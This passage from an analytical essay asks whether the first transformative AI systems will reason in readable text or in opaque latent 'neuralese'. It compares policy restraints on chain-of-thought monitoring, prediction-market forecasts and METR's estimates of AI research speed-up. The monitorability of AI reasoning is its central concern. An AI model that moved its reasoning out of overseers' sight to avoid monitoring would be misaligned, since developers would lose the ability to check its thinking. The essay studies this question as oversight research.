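So the fragility of text is a good reason to develop other tools, but not to give up text before they work. If they do work, they will weaken the case for text and could make latent reasoning more likely. The Forum's recommendation explicitly applies only until interpretability offers similar insight, and Hubinger's rule would allow a latent model if the monitor could read its internals.

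### Which restraints bind?

| Restraint | Would it stop a latent model? | What backs it up |
|---|---|---|
| Forum's preference for text | Only if the gain were small | Reputation |
| OpenAI's rule against supervising reasoning | No | OpenAI's own discipline |
| OpenAI's limit on lost monitoring | Possibly, but the limit is undefined | OpenAI's own judgement |
| EU code of practice | No | Reports to the AI Office |
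| White House Accord | No | Voluntary commitments |
| A company's need to monitor its own agents | Yes, until it trusts another method | The cost of accidents |

Only the last of these clearly constrains developers today, and it will do so for as long as companies believe they need the text. The others are statements of intent, or rules that a latent model could satisfy.

The gap is widest for models used only inside the company. A system that greatly speeds up AI research would be valuable to its developer well before release, and the European report isn't due until a model reaches the market. Redwood's disclosures and Hubinger's test would cover internal models, but they are only proposals. OpenAI already requires Astra models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them, and it monitors their full records, including the chain of thought. It could add a limit on opaque depth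 to those checks without waiting for a law or for its competitors.

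## What do forecasters expect, and how much depends on timing?

Little would stop a developer from switching to latent reasoning if it ever worked clearly better than reasoning in text. Whether the first transformative systems think in text therefore depends partly on whether a good latent design arrives before a thirtyfold speed-up of AI research. Forecasters have made estimates for both events, but many of the forecasts about latent reasoning come from a few dozen people betting play money, and most address a different question from Roger's.

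### Roger's question

In 2023 Roger estimated a chance of about 20% that all three Translucent Thoughts hypotheses are true, provided that AI able to automate all cognitive tasks arrives before 2030. Only one of the three is about the language such systems reason in, so his estimate implies at least a 20% chance that they will reason in human language. The chance could be higher, because the remaining 80% includes cases where that hypothesis is true but another is false. For example, three independent hypotheses with a 58% chance each would also have about a 20% chance of all being true.

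Roger put the broader question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money called mana. The market, *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?*, stood at 47% in December 2025, down from 56% that May. By December, only ten people had traded a total of 208 mana, about a fifth of what the site gives each new user, so one person could have caused the whole drop.

The market can stay open until 2100, so its price covers every possible arrival date. A trader who expects the thirtyfold speed-up in 2045 has to guess how AI will work then.

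Traders thought text was more likely for Roger's two weaker milestones. On Manifold, they gave it a 70% chance in *Will the first AI to pass a 2-hour adversarial Turing test primarily use text?* and 83% in *Will the first AI to achieve 90% accuracy at interview APPS problems primarily use text?*, which is about programming. The higher chances make sense if weaker systems come sooner and look more like the models people already know. But only four people had traded on the Turing test and two on the programming problems, so this is very weak evidence.

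### When will a leading model switch?

The best-known date, March 2027, comes from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors. That month, a fictional company's AI researchers make a series of breakthroughs, one of which lets its model pass rich internal states, called neuralese, to itself and store them in memory alongside its written notes. The largest research speed-ups come later in the story, so the first system to speed up research thirtyfold would already think partly in neuralese. Kokotajlo and his co-authors called themselves "highly uncertain", and the date in their story is not a probability estimate.

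Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected something similar. The first 13 forecasters to answer *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) gave a median date of June 2027, with a 50% chance of a release between September 2026 and September 2028 and about a 10% chance of one after 2029. By November 2025, 49 people had taken part and the estimate was 1 December 2027. It had moved more than five months later in less than six months, so the expected wait had hardly shortened.

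Traders on Manifold also came to expect latent reasoning later. In the market *Will the state-of-the-art AI model use latent space to reason by 2026?*, the price fell from 18% in April 2025 to 3% that December. One trader had bet on yes after hearing an interview with Jack Rae, a technical lead on Google's Gemini 2.5. According to the trader, Rae didn't want to make latent reasoning taboo and thought it would need interpretability, which future capabilities would probably make easier.

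The creator of that market then opened another on Manifold with later dates, *By which date will the state-of-the-art LLM use latent space to reason?* In April 2026, after 16 people had traded, it gave probabilities of 39% by January 2027, 57% by January 2028 and 65% by January 2029.

### Why Astra could count as both text and latent reasoning

The two markets use very different criteria, so their forecasts don't necessarily agree, even though 57% for latent reasoning leaves 43% for text, close to the 47% in Roger's market. In the latent-space market, a model has switched if it runs an internal state through the same weights a second time before writing a token. Any mixture of latent reasoning and text counts as latent. Roger's limit allows hundreds of such passes.

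Astra could resolve one market in favour of latent reasoning and still count as thinking in text in the other. When a trader asked about Huginn's looped design in November 2025, the creator of the latent-space market thought it would count. According to The Information, Astra uses a similar method. If Astra does loop its layers, and the creator considers it the best reasoning model on any date since its release, that market resolves yes for January 2027 and both later dates. Yet Astra probably uses less than 1% of the operations Roger allows.

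The 39%, 57% and 65% figures date from five months before Astra's release, so they are now better evidence of what traders expected then than of what will happen.

*A Concrete Roadmap*, the 2025 paper on safety cases, came with a stricter question on Manifold, *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* To count, a model's design must let an internal state pass through part of the network "an arbitrary number of times" without becoming a token. Coconut's design would meet this requirement, but one with a fixed number of loops, such as Nanbeige4.2's two, shouldn't. The model must also be one of the three to five best in the world, and companies must be using it for real work, at least internally. In December 2025, the market had seven traders, and its probabilities were 38% by January 2027, 54% by January 2028 and 87% by January 2030.

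Manifold's *Non-token based CoTs in SOTA reasoning models EOY 2026?* uses almost the same definition and lists designs like Huginn as qualifying examples. Huginn can run any number of loops, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether Astra can, so it is unclear whether Astra would qualify.

A third kind of criterion doesn't depend on architecture. Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"*, which runs to the end of 2030, stood at 70%, with 22 traders. Its creator would probably resolve it yes if people can't follow a leading model's thinking. That includes a chain of thought that starts in English and becomes unintelligible during training, which most definitions of neuralese treat as a different problem.

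| Question | Price | What counts | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| First thirtyfold system mainly uses text | 47% | At most 100,000 heavy operations between readable tokens, and long thoughts | Within the limit |
| Best model reasons in latent space by January 2028 | 57% | One repeated pass through the same weights | Counts, if it loops |
| At least one leading model uses neuralese by January 2028 | 54% | Any number of passes without a token | Depends on its design |
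| Leading model thinks in neuralese by the end of 2030 | 70% | People can't follow the thinking | Doesn't count while its text is readable |

The most thinly traded markets are inconsistent with each other. In Manifold's *By what date will all SOTA reasoning models use neuralese?*, the price for January 2028 was 59%, higher than the 54% for at least one such model, though all leading models can't use neuralese unless at least one does. The earlier prices were consistent, at 74% for at least one model by the end of 2026 and 38% for all of them by the following day. Only one person had traded in each of the two inconsistent markets, so the mismatch mostly shows that nobody had corrected the prices.

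### How near is a thirtyfold speed-up?

The most detailed outside estimate of how much AI speeds up research comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration.

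METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Roger uses an older baseline, the tools of 2020. If AI tools had already made progress 1.2 times as fast before October 2025, the total speed-up is about twofold. A thirtyfold speed-up is 15 times that, or nearly four doublings away.

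Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure. Those who used the company's strongest internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. People may simply overestimate the help they get, but even an accurate measure of output can exaggerate the effect on research. In a note from July, METR (2026) started from the finding that Anthropic's contributors were producing eight times as much code, and worked out how much more research that allowed:

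U = [β · g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)), with g^σ / U^(σ−1) = 8

Here U is the overall gain in a researcher's productivity, g is the speed-up in coding, β is the weight of coding in the work, and σ measures how easily more code can make up for less of everything else. Suppose coding is half the work and researchers can produce eight times as much code. Then U is 2.9 if σ is 2, and about 2.75 if σ is 0.5, so researchers would become less than three times as productive, almost regardless of σ. AI progress may speed up by less, since experiments also need chips.

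A survey from May gives a similar range. METR (2026) found that people thought AI tools made them about three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They estimated that the gain in value was 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected it to be 2.5 times in March 2027. At that pace a thirtyfold gain would be far away, though METR saw reasons to doubt the answers.

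Companies set their own warning levels much lower than Roger's. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by July. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #193* that Anthropic has told investors it may "imminently" meet its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks the company already has. If a roughly twofold speed-up is enough, a company could pass this threshold years, or at least several doublings, before Roger's.

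METR's figure of 1.9 comes from benchmark scores, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do. They favour tasks that a program can grade, while real work is messier. From June to October, the length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed with 80% reliability in the company's own work grew far more slowly than in *AI 2027* or in extrapolations from METR's benchmark.

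Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his summary of METR's view, which is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, partly to avoid showing competitors how to go faster. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a new architecture contributed to the acceleration.

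### Arrival dates keep moving

METR's report changed some forecasts considerably. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher, a system that could take over all parts of AI research, moved from around 2030 to 2027. All the forecasters in the AI Futures Project's update now expect one in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

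These forecasts should have wide error bars. Less than a year earlier, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The forecasters had reasons for changing their minds, but dates that move by several years in both directions can't support a precise estimate of anything that depends on them.

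Among milestones with recent forecasts, a superhuman AI researcher is the closest to a thirtyfold speed-up, though it is defined differently. If one arrives in 2027, it will probably resemble the models of 2026, because its developers will have much the same training software, chips and data. To replace text with a latent design, they would have to get that design to work in small models, then in large ones, then with RL and with millions of users. No published design that replaces text has got far through these steps.

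A year is still long enough for a company to try several designs. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and Z.ai added loops to an existing model without starting again. Short timelines favour readable text mainly because they make deep recurrence from token to token less likely. They have much less effect on the chance of a few more loops, which Roger's definition allows anyway.

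### Adding up the dates

To combine forecasts of arrival with forecasts of a switch, take each possible arrival date i and multiply the chance that transformative AI arrives then by the chance that no switch has happened yet:

P(text) = Σ P(arrival at i) × P(no switch by i)

The latent-space market's prices of 39%, 57% and 65% leave chances of 61%, 43% and 35% that no switch has happened by January 2027, 2028 and 2029. Suppose the chances of arrival on those dates are 20%, 30% and 50%. These weights are only an illustration, not anyone's forecast. Then

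P(text) = 0.2 × 0.61 + 0.3 × 0.43 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.43

Other illustrative weights give other answers:

| Weight on January 2027, 2028 and 2029 | Chance of text |
|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 50% |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 43% |
| 0%, 40%, 60% | 38% |

The last row is the most realistic of the three, since January 2027 is only weeks away and AI research is far below thirty times its old speed. With these prices, any set of weights gives a result between 35% and 61%. Timing matters much more at later dates. In the stricter market, which had only seven traders, the chance that no leading model would have switched by January 2030 was 13%, so anyone who trusted that market and expected transformative AI in that month would give text a 13% chance.

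### Where the sum goes wrong

The calculation treats any switch, by the market's criterion, as the end of text. Astra may already have met that criterion. If it has, the chance of no switch is zero on every date, and so is the calculated chance of text, even though Astra still writes out its long derivations. The formula needs another term for systems that switch by the market's standard but still pass Roger's test. With q for the share of such cases,

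P(text) = P(no switch) + q × P(switch)

If we start from 43%, the result is 71% when q is 50% and 89% when q is 80%. q affects the answer more than any plausible change in the arrival dates would, but nobody has published an estimate of it. The evidence that extra loops stop helping after the first few suggests that q is high, though a breakthrough in passing hidden states from token to token would suggest that it is low.

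The sum also assumes that the arrival of transformative AI and the switch to latent reasoning are independent. They wouldn't be if latent reasoning turned out to be what makes AI transformative. Suppose there is a 57% chance of a real switch by January 2028, and transformative AI has a 60% chance of arriving by then if the switch happens but only a 20% chance if it doesn't. The chance that transformative AI arrives with text is then 0.43 × 0.2, or 8.6%, and the chance that it arrives without text is 0.57 × 0.6, or 34.2%. Text would be involved in only 20% of the cases where transformative AI arrives, instead of 43% if the two were independent. If scaling up today's text models is enough to produce transformative AI, the dependence is much weaker.

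The other connection runs through AI researchers, who could discover the new design themselves, as in *AI 2027*. In that case the calendar is a poor guide. Suppose the speed-up starts at 2 and doubles every six months. It reaches 30 in just under two years, but by then the companies have made as much progress as researchers with 2020's tools would have made in

(30 − 2) × 0.5 / ln 2 ≈ 20 years

The latent-space market's prices imply a 19% chance of a switch during 2028 if none happens earlier. If that rate holds for each calendar year, the chance of no switch in two years is 66%. But if the rate applies to each year's worth of ordinary research, and AI speeds up research enough to fit 20 years' worth into those two, the chance falls below 2%. So transformative AI could arrive soon and still not resemble today's models.

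This second figure understates the chance that AI systems will reason in text if latent reasoning has a basic flaw, because then more research wouldn't make a switch more likely each year. AI researchers may also find ways for models to reason in text with less compute. The traders may have already allowed for some acceleration, in which case applying their 19% to each year of research counts that acceleration twice.

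A sudden jump in research speed would also make it more likely that the first transformative systems still use text. If a single new model took research from three times its old speed to thirty times within three months, only about three years' worth of progress would happen in that time, and the same 19% rate would leave a 54% chance that AI systems had not yet switched away from text.
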